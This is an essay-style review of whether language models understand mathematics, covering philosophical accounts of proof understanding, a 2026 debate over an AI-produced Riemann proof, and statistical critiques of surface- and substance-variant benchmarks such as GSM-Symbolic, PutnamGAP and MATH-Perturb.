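In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) turn Poincaré's remark into a definition: someone understands a proof if and only if they have been able to rationally reconstruct its plan. A plan is a tree of intentions. The intention to prove the theorem is at the top, and it branches into smaller and smaller intentions, down to those that a single inference can fulfil.

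Their example is a proof that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every whole number *n*, which treats even and odd numbers separately:

if *n* = 2*k*, then *n*² + 3*n* = 2(2*k*² + 3*k*)
if *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² + 3*n* = 2(2*k*² + 5*k* + 2)

The reader first has to recover the tree, which here contains the author's intentions to prove the even case, prove the odd case, and then combine them. The reader also has to reproduce the reasoning behind each branching, such as why the author split the numbers into even and odd. One good reason is that writing *n* as 2*k* or 2*k* + 1 brings out a factor of 2. Someone who sees this can adapt the plan, for example by using three cases to prove that 3 always divides *n*³ + 2*n*.

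To check whether a model can recover a tree, a tester could remove the signposts from new proofs and compare the model's outline with the author's. Testing the second part needs a problem that requires changing the old plan, as *n*³ + 2*n* does, but a textbook exercise like this would be too familiar.

Hamami and Morris wrote about human agents, but they note that the reasoning they describe is closely related to the tactics used by theorem-proving programs, so its operations have counterparts in software. A critic may still object that a model has no real intentions and so cannot reconstruct anybody's plan. This is Searle's position, and no performance on proofs will satisfy a critic who holds it.

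### Understanding as the product

The American mathematician William Thurston thought the understanding that mattered was people's. The mathematician Bessis (2026) uses his words as the motto of the essay *The fall of the theorem economy*: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In a passage that Avigad quotes, Thurston attributed the resulting controversy to a "continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", and hardly at all to doubts about the theorem.

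A model could also meet Thurston's standard by helping people understand mathematics. To test this, researchers could give some readers the model's account of a theorem and others a good human account, then set both groups related problems. But the standard measures what a piece of mathematics does for its readers, which is poor evidence about whatever produced it. A good textbook would also pass, and nobody thinks a textbook understands its contents.

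Bessis adds that proofs are often the easier part. For one of his own theorems, the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts to express it. Once he had the right definitions, the proof took a few pages. This suggests that tests of a model's understanding should also examine whether people find its definitions useful.

### The dispute of late 2026

These old concerns became urgent once AI systems began to settle famous problems. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medalists published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". One of its main claims was that mathematics is about understanding, not just results. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

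Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered them in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, changes over time. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and then computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. They routinely use theorems they haven't digested, so using formally verified machine proofs would add to their tools. Nguyen also called understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people can benefit from truths they don't understand.

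History partly supports this, since mathematicians do accept proofs that no individual can take in. But Thurston's account of the four-colour theorem suggests that people can accept a result and still want to understand it. If so, mathematicians have changed their standard for accepting a result but not for understanding one.

Later that month, Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student at Stanford, criticized the formal definition of proof in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Under this definition, which Nesterov credits to David Hilbert, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Nesterov called the claim that mathematics rests on such proofs a "convenient lie", because no mathematician seems ever to have tried to publish one. By contrast, people treat a program as something that runs, and they happily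 use neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess although nobody can explain what chess insight the networks' numbers contain.

The comparison separates having a formal derivation from having an argument that mathematicians can follow, two standards that used to go together. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further, arguing that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematical practice.

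After the announcement of the Riemann proof in November, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede defended the human standard in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argued that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, meaning mathematicians can grasp the ideas and pass them on. Such proofs give people "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem, because in principle they can check the argument themselves without trusting anyone. De Toffoli and Duede admitted that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that the usual explanation for why they still succeed is that someone could formalise them. They thought the flood of AI-generated formal proofs might lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal of proof.

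In earlier work, *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) had sketched a notion of proof for human agents that does not reduce to deduction from axioms. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, had contrasted language models with the program used to prove the four-colour theorem. They argued that the program automated human forms of reasoning, whereas the opacity of language models makes it harder to gain the same kind of knowledge from their output.

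A model can write an intelligible and shareable proof. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that many of the papers OpenAI released in October contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections. To test whether a proof is shareable, mathematicians could try to present it at a blackboard without the model's help. The Riemann proof currently fails this test. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

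The condition that you could check a proof yourself "in principle" is less clear. A person reading one line a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 136 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. No one person could do that in practice, but a group could divide up the work, as mathematicians did with the classification of finite simple groups. The group might still confirm every line without understanding why the theorem holds. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that people cannot grasp the proof's ideas is therefore stronger than their complaint that people cannot check it.

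### Whose understanding?

None of this shows that Claude failed to understand the Riemann proof. People may find a proof opaque because it contains no graspable ideas, is too long, or uses unfamiliar ideas. Some evidence suggests that models have their own habits in writing proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), researchers asked models to re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what the system allowed. In what they cited, the models' proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and this held across models and repeated runs. The researchers suggest that this distinct style may be why people find AI proofs hard to interpret. A model could have a stable style whether it understood the mathematics or matched templates.

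A readable proof doesn't settle whether a language model understands mathematics either. Hadari and Koberda point out that explanations in a paper no longer establish that the person who submitted it understands the work, and they leave open whether the machine understands it.

A tester could examine the model's understanding of a formal proof even if no person understood the argument. The tester could weaken one assumption, ask the model to say without running Lean which steps would fail and why, and then run Lean to see where the proof breaks. Correct predictions would show that the model could track what depends on what, which is part of Hamami and Morris's definition. The tester could check the rest of the definition by asking the model to adapt the proof's plan to a related theorem.

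### Facts or words?

One way to test whether the dispute is about the word "understanding" is to restate it without the word. Much of the disagreement then becomes factual questions that researchers could answer by experiment, such as whether a model can identify where a proof uses an assumption, whether it can adapt a plan, and whether mathematicians can learn the argument from what it writes.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede could reserve it for arguments that people can grasp, and Nguyen could use it for anything formally verified, but they might still agree about every property of the Riemann proof.

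Even if everyone agreed on what models can do and on how to use words like "understand", Thurston's followers and Nguyen would still disagree about how much is lost when a true theorem has a proof that nobody understands. They would be disagreeing about what mathematics is for, which does not depend on what goes on inside a model.

Searle's question would also remain. Hadari and Koberda describe understanding as always being about something, so a mind that understands groups has thoughts about groups. A model might reason flawlessly about groups even if its symbols meant something only to its readers. Inferentialists would say that the symbols' meaning consists entirely in their role in such reasoning. Searle would disagree, because the symbols would still mean nothing to the model. Both sides would expect the same results on a mathematics test.

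## Changing the surface but not the mathematics

Researchers can partly test whether a language model understands mathematics by changing a problem's wording, names, numbers or representation so that the same mathematics still solves it. The new problem is a surface variant of the original. A pupil who can work out how many pens there are in 17 boxes of 24 can do the same for lemons in crates, and a model that understands multiplication should also do equally well on both. A model that relies on surface patterns, or remembers the answer to the original, should do worse on the variant.

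A lower score can have other causes, though. New wording can be harder to read, new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a small difference can be due to chance. Much of the debate since 2024 has been about which causes explain the lower scores.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, following rules that kept the questions sensible, such as requiring a whole number as the answer. They then ran 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test, each time showing the model eight worked examples and asking for a chain of thought.

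Changing only the names of people, places and foods had little effect on the average score, while changing the numbers had more. When both changed, most models did worse than on the original questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the middle of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, because GSM8K is public and popular.

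The table shows some of the results, including those of two further experiments.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
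| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The added conditions made the questions longer. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the answer becomes $18. The longer questions need more steps, so they are not surface variants, and a solver who understands them but makes occasional slips will also do worse on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, but they also noted that one extra clause can add more than one step.

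GSM-Symbolic concluded that the models could not reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The table supports this much better for the small models than for GPT-4o, whose score hardly changed when the problems had new names and numbers.

### Were the drops real?

A score on 100 questions is a noisy measurement. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score between 84 and 96, depending on which questions it gets. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. Because an average of 50 scores is very precise, even a small difference was statistically significant.

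In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) objected that this was the wrong test. The original 100 questions are also a sample, so a fair comparison has to allow for chance in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of their paper that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

Chance also accounts for the variation among the 50 new scores, which the Apple team had found striking. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%. If it had that chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores would have had a standard deviation of about 4 points, more than the reported 3.

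Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that chance should not decide whether a solver gets a question right. A solver should get either all the renamed versions right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the question. Gemma 2 9B instead failed some renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly. The researchers accepted that people also make slips, but thought these would be very rare in simple arithmetic with pen and paper.

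This is a reasonable standard for an ideal solver, but the experiment applied it unevenly. Every model except the o1 models always chose the most probable next token, so it would have given the same answer to the original question every time. A model that got the original right by luck therefore looked reliable on it. The 50 variants exposed unreliability that a single run of the original could not.

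Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and analysed it with a mixed model. In this kind of statistical model, the odds of a right answer depend on two things:

log-odds of a right answer = ease of the template + effect of being a variant

The ease is a separate number for each of the 100 templates, because some questions are harder than others, while the effect of being a variant is a single number for all of them. The analysis is called "mixed" because it combines this shared effect with differences between questions. It compares each original with its own 50 variants, so an easy template does not distort the result. To find out how much the result depended on the choice of questions, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random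 from the original 100, with repeats allowed.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but the difference was statistically significant for only eight. When the researchers corrected for having tested 20 models, only phi-2's drop remained significant. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and its odds of a right answer on a variant were about a quarter of its odds on the original.

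The drops that were not statistically significant may still be real, because a study with only 100 originals could easily miss a loss of 3 points, and several models lost about that much. However, some of the larger drops Apple reported look like errors. Apple reported that Gemma 7B fell from 50% to 25.6%, but the table gives the same 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version. In the rerun, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

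### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this and judged the difference too small to matter. To measure its effect, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 5, 20 and 300 gets 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5, so the total grows with both the size and the quantity of the numbers. When they included this total in the mixed model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

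They then asked the eight models to write a short Python function instead of calculating the answer themselves. With this prompt, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so the model with the clearest drop could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones but had trouble with the arithmetic. For two other models, the base version of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, larger numbers did not explain the drop, and the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns. But their drops were no longer significant when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt.

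Some small models from 2024 did worse when names and numbers changed, for several different reasons, but *GSM-Symbolic* does not show that language models in general fail after such changes. The re-evaluation did not include GPT-4o or the o1 models.

### An irrelevant clause

Długosz and colleagues explicitly left out the part of the study with the largest drops. In GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. An invented example is:

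*Nadia plants 12 rows of 9 tulips. Seven of the tulips are yellow. How many tulips does she plant?*

The answer is 108, but a solver that turns every number into an operation might subtract 7 and answer 101. The models made many mistakes of this kind. Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 percentage points lower than on the full GSM8K test, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. One question gave current prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and asked what a customer should pay now. The o1-preview model reduced every price by 10%.

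These losses are far too large to be chance, and larger numbers in the questions can't explain them either. Worked examples in the prompt did not bring most of the tested models back to their earlier scores in either of two versions of the experiment. In one, all eight examples were variants of the question the model had to answer, without the irrelevant clause. In the other, the examples came from different questions and showed that such clauses should be ignored.

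This looks like template matching. Many school problems mention a group of items because the solver has to subtract them, and the models did the usual subtraction without checking whether it made sense. But this conclusion holds only if the clauses are irrelevant. One question asked how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the word "if" could lead a reader to take it into account.

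*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, examined this problem. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then lost accuracy, much as the 2024 models had. But many of the new clauses were relevant. In a basketball question, for example, one clause made three of the baskets worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 checked all the clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On these, the three models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

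The test included the same 2024 version of GPT-4o that had fallen to 63.1% on Apple's questions, so newer models cannot explain the difference. Either many of Apple's clauses were ambiguous or the filter left only clauses that are easy to ignore. The second possibility is a concern because a language model did the filtering and may have rejected the very clauses that mislead language models. Claude Opus, checking the same clauses, would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drop vanished for its selection too. But checking whether Apple's clauses had the same faults would require seeing them. The tulip question has only one sensible answer, and so do some of Apple's published examples, which the models still got wrong.

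Training can reduce this weakness. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built word problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant material. The irrelevant material led models to choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors. Models trained on problems with strong distractions did better, including on kinds of problem not seen in training. This suggests the models of 2024 had learned a habit from school problems in which every number matters.

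### Putnam problems with new constants

School problems are too easy for the strongest models' scores to drop much. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. It collects 522 problems with a single checkable answer and includes programs that produce variants of 100 of them. For 63 problems, the programs change only the wording and the names of variables, so the answer stays the same, while for the other 37 they also change the constants. One problem asks how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2,011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053, or 23,398 if the upper limit is changed to 4,680. A solver who has found the general formula, 5*n* − 2, where *n* is the upper limit, can answer both versions.

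One row of their results shows how easily noise can mislead. The open model Llama 3.1 70B solved 11 of the 100 originals and 6 of the variants, so its score nearly halved. If these were two independent samples, the usual test would compare the difference with the variation expected by chance, using the combined success rate of 8.5%:

*z* = (0.11 − 0.06) / √(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.3

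Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in five.

The samples are not independent, however, because each variant comes from one of the originals. A paired test therefore counts only the pairs where the model solved one problem and failed the other, because the rest give no evidence about the effect of the change. Suppose the model solved five originals but failed their variants, and never did the reverse. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. If eight pairs went that way and three went the other, the scores would still be 5 points apart, but chance would produce a split that uneven 23% of the time. Readers can't run this test because the published table gives only the totals, averaged over five runs.

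The results for the other models strengthen the case. Of the 21 models in the table, 18 did worse on the variants, two did equally well and one did better. Such a lopsided result would be extremely improbable if the models were independent and equally likely to do better or worse. But they are not independent, because they all answered the same 100 problems. If the variants happened to be slightly harder, most models would do worse for a reason unrelated to pattern matching. Agreement among models makes it unlikely that the drop is an accident of one model's run, but it does not identify the cause. The same limitation applies to the 19 models out of 20 in the re-evaluation of *GSM-Symbolic*.

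For the strongest model, o1-preview, the table shows a fall from 51% to 43%. (The abstract of the paper gives a fall of 19.6 points, which does not match.)

Gulati and colleagues also simulated contamination by training a model further until it had largely memorised the originals. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. Memorisation can therefore produce a much larger gap than any they observed in the models as released. Part of the rise on the variants may also come from recall, because most variants have the same answer as the original.

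### Renaming the variables

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) introduces PutnamGAP, a larger set made from all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Each problem has four versions that differ only in their variable names, so the mathematics is certain to be the same. The new names are descriptive, unrelated to the problem, misleading or garbled. In a 1938 problem about the shape of a buoy, for example, the volume *V* became "volume", "calendar", "surfacearea" and "mnbvcxza".

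A fifth version, the kernel rewrite, changed the problem's setting and answer but was meant to preserve the plan of the proof. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 18 models tested. Language models graded the solutions using reference answers, and people who checked a tenth of the grades found few errors.

| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Misleading names | Garbled names | Kernel rewrite |
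|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

All 18 models did worse with misleading names and with garbled ones, but never by more than 6 points. With over a thousand problems, drops of 4 or 5 points are hard to attribute to chance. Descriptive names made little difference, and three models, including o3, did at least 1 point better with them.

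Hao and colleagues also counted how often a model failed a variant of a problem after solving the original. Over all the models, this happened with about a third of the renamed problems. Total accuracy fell by only a few points, however, so the models must also have solved many renamed versions of problems they had failed at first. Many of the failures are probably due to ordinary inconsistency between attempts at hard problems. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed to give each model the unchanged problems again and count the failures.

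Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave four of the models the opening of a correct solution to renamed problems that each had failed. With an expert's opening, the models solved significantly more of these problems than with no opening. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the names changed to match, did not help significantly. If the models had only lost track of the names, their own openings should have reminded them.

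The kernel rewrites lowered accuracy more, typically by around 10 points. Hao and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness is an inability to carry a plan over to a new setting. But a rewrite can also make a problem harder. Another language model judged 487 of the rewrites harder than the originals, 27 easier and 537 equally difficult. On those 537 problems, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, compared with up to 2.0 points for the renamed versions. Most of the loss may therefore come from harder problems, though a small difference remains.

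They later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems. Its score fell by 3 to 12 points on the renamed versions, but only the drop with garbled names was statistically significant. The sample is too small to show whether the model was more or less fragile than the earlier ones.

### Alice's sisters and reworded problems

A model can slip at many points in a hard competition problem, so a failure on an easy question can be more revealing. One example is the "Alice in Wonderland" problem: Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is seven, because Alice is their sister too.

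The preprint *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often failed this question. The published version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), focuses on how much the results varied. When the researchers changed details such as the numbers of siblings, without changing the question's structure or difficulty, a model's accuracy could rise or fall sharply. Many models that did well on standard tests scored close to zero on some versions of the question, and often gave plausible explanations for their wrong answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better, but their scores also varied across versions.

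Difficult arithmetic or confusing text can't easily explain this, because control questions of a similar form showed that the models could read the sentences and handle the numbers. Someone who realises that Alice counts as a sister should do so for any number of siblings. The result is the best evidence in this group of studies that a surface change can affect the reasoning itself. But it comes from one small family of questions, which Nezhurina and colleagues chose because models failed it. They concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile, not that the models had none. Newer models may have learned the answer, since the question has been public since 2024.

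Broader tests of rewording have found smaller effects. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% on the original problems and 96.4% on reworded ones, while the open reasoning model Qwen3-32B fell from 89.2% to 84.8%. Phi-4 scored about 48% on both sets. Training it to reason at length produced Phi-4-reasoning, which scored much higher but fell from 81.5% to 78.5% when the problems were reworded.

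Notation can matter more than wording. In the matrix tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did much worse with LaTeX than with plain tables or lists, although mathematicians read LaTeX every day.

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark of April 2026 goes further and applies 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME, a high-school competition with whole-number answers. Hao and colleagues report that frontier models largely withstood the changes, while open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were more fragile. In another experiment, models had to solve several unchanged AIME problems in a single prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did almost as well on the last problem as when they were given it alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 and all the open-weight models did worse. Because the last problem was unchanged, a fall in accuracy there shows that a model has trouble with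 a long or crowded text, not that it has memorised a particular wording.

### Why a drop may remain

The gap has narrowed with newer models, mostly on easy problems. Small models of 2024 often lost 4 to 8 points when the names and numbers in school problems changed, while GPT-4o lost almost nothing. On Putnam problems, which the models of 2025 still often got wrong, a gap of a few points was common. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern with o1-preview, whose better performance on common tasks than on rare ones reappeared when the tasks became harder. Near-perfect scores on easy variants therefore do not show that a model would be as consistent on problems at the limit of its ability. None of these studies tested the models of late 2026.

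Contamination should matter most when a change to a problem alters its answer, because a remembered answer is then wrong. This could explain why new numbers in GSM8K questions lowered accuracy more than new names did, though harder arithmetic could also explain it. Contamination does not explain well why accuracy fell in PutnamGAP when only the variables were renamed, because a model that recognised the problem could still have given the remembered answer.

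If models lose points because the renamed problems are harder to read, awkward names should lower their scores more than helpful ones, and in PutnamGAP they did. A mathematician would also make more mistakes if a volume were called "surfacearea" throughout a long proof. Hao and colleagues did not give the renamed problems to people, so nobody knows whether people would lose more or fewer points than the few the models lost. Some would count keeping a definition in mind despite a misleading name as part of understanding mathematics, but it is a small part.

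A lack of understanding is the most convincing explanation when a model fails on a clearly worded problem with trivial arithmetic. The question about Alice's sisters and the best examples from GSM-NoOp fit this description. The evidence for both comes mainly from models released in 2024 and early 2025.

A better experiment would use unpublished problems, each written in two versions that people find equally easy to read. Researchers would give both versions to some human solvers and, many times, to each model. Neither version could benefit from having appeared in the training data, and the repeated attempts would separate the effect of the wording from the models' ordinary inconsistency.

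A model that scores as well on surface variants as on the original problems might still be matching templates, because the usual method works on both. To detect this, researchers have to change the problem so that the usual steps fail, as the benchmark MATH-Perturb does.

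## Changing the mathematics but not the surface

The least value of *x* + 1/*x* for positive *x* is 2. This is a standard inequality with a one-line proof:

*x* + 1/*x* − 2 = (√*x* − 1/√*x*)² ≥ 0

The square is 0 when *x* = 1, so the expression reaches 2 there. Now suppose a question asks for the least value when *x* ≥ 2. A solver who recites the standard inequality answers 2. The inequality still holds, but *x* can no longer be 1, so the expression stays above 2. It grows as *x* increases from 1, so its least value is 5/2, at *x* = 2.

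The new question is a substantive variant, which looks like a familiar problem but makes the usual answer wrong. A surface variant, such as asking for the least value of *t* + 1/*t* for positive *t*, doesn't distinguish a solver who understands the inequality from one who matches a template, because both answer 2. If the question asks for the least value of *x* + 1/*x* with *x* ≥ 2, the first solver answers 5/2 and the second still answers 2. Someone who understood the question but made an arithmetic mistake might answer 7/3, whereas an answer of 2 suggests template matching.

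One such question is not enough, because a solver could learn another template, such as "if there is a restriction, substitute the endpoint". For *x* ≥ 1/2, that rule gives 5/2 again, but the right answer is 2, since *x* can be 1. A fair test therefore needs some changes that alter the answer and some that don't.

### MATH-Perturb

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from the hardest problems in the MATH collection. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one, and both have a different answer from the original. A second person checked each answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem on which the reasoning model o1-mini gave a different answer from theirs. This left 279 problems of each kind.

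In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in a row. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 of them form a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in a row, now with the second presenter in the middle. When three people sit in a row, this happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions, reduced them to "all three people must be sitting consecutively" and answered 1/12.

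Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, none newer than December 2024. They allowed no tools, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every case. The table shows some of the results. For the last column, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Hard, with original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
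| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

All 18 models scored lower on the hard problems than on the originals, by between 5 and 32 percentage points. Most of them dropped far less on the simple versions, and the three reasoning models barely dropped at all.

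### Greater difficulty or the wrong method?

The hard problems really are harder, as the instructions to the doctoral students required, so even a solver who never misapplied a method would lose points on them. The drop in scores therefore can't be attributed to template matching alone. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them more difficult, and most models did worse, including GPT-5.

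Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to hard problems. They estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from using the old method, or assuming the old conditions, without checking that they still applied. The other errors were miscalculations, missed cases, unjustified claims and gaps in knowledge.

These shares give a rough estimate of how much of each model's drop came from misapplying the old method. o1-mini failed 56 hard problems after solving the original or the simple version. If 40% of those failures came from a misapplied method, that is about 22 problems, or 8% of the test, which would explain about half of its 16-point drop. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 10 of the 26 points lost. But the 40% comes from eight errors in only 20 solutions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

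The count may also be generous. One hard problem asks for the smallest whole number *n* with

⌊*n*²/9⌋ − ⌊*n*/3⌋² = 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. The original had 4 and 2 in place of 9 and 3, and asked for all such numbers. In some attempts o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 and then gave both, although the question asked only for the smaller. Huang and colleagues count this as memorisation. But o1-mini had solved the new equation, and its mistake was to answer the old question about it.

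A stricter count includes only wrong answers that equal the answer to the original problem. There were 9 of these among o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard problems, and 13 among Claude's 171. This count misses cases where the old method gives a new wrong number, so the true share is probably between the two estimates.

The models could often notice the change. When the researchers gave Claude the altered seating problem 20 times, it answered correctly 10 times, and only 3 of its 10 errors came from reverting to the original problem. So Claude could solve the altered problem, but not reliably.

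Showing a model the original solution helped a lot with the simple versions, where Claude's score rose from 58% to 83%. On the hard versions, most models gained less than 5 points. With the solution in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models learned something useful from the original solution but were also misled by it. Some of the new failures may be ordinary inconsistency between attempts, though, and the researchers did not report how many. Even so, nearly every model did better on the hard problems with the original solution than with a random worked example from the same subject.

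### Riddles without the trick

If a model fails on an altered problem that is easier than the original, added difficulty can't explain the failure. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so four people can take one each.

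Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every riddle ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on the altered riddles, the model's reasoning assumed a trick that was no longer there. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is very good evidence that memorized answers caused some of the errors.

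However, the researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results don't show what the models would answer after a long chain of thought. Many of the riddles also depend on wordplay rather than mathematics, and the question "How is this possible?" hints at a trick.

People also apply a practised method where it does not fit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In 1942 Abraham Luchins described an experiment in which people measured out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems of this kind, people had to get 20 from jars of 23, 49 and 3. Many used the long method again, although 23 − 3 is enough. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25,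 the long method gives 42, and some people who had practised it did not find 28 − 3. That last problem is a substantive variant, and nobody took these failures as evidence that people could not subtract.

Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults, who did the opposite of the models:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

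The human scores show that the altered riddles were clear and fairly easy, a check that MATH-Perturb lacks. They are less useful for comparing people with models. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the people had no remembered answer to misapply, whereas the models had many. A fair comparison would teach people the original riddles before giving them the altered ones, much as Luchins's participants practised first.

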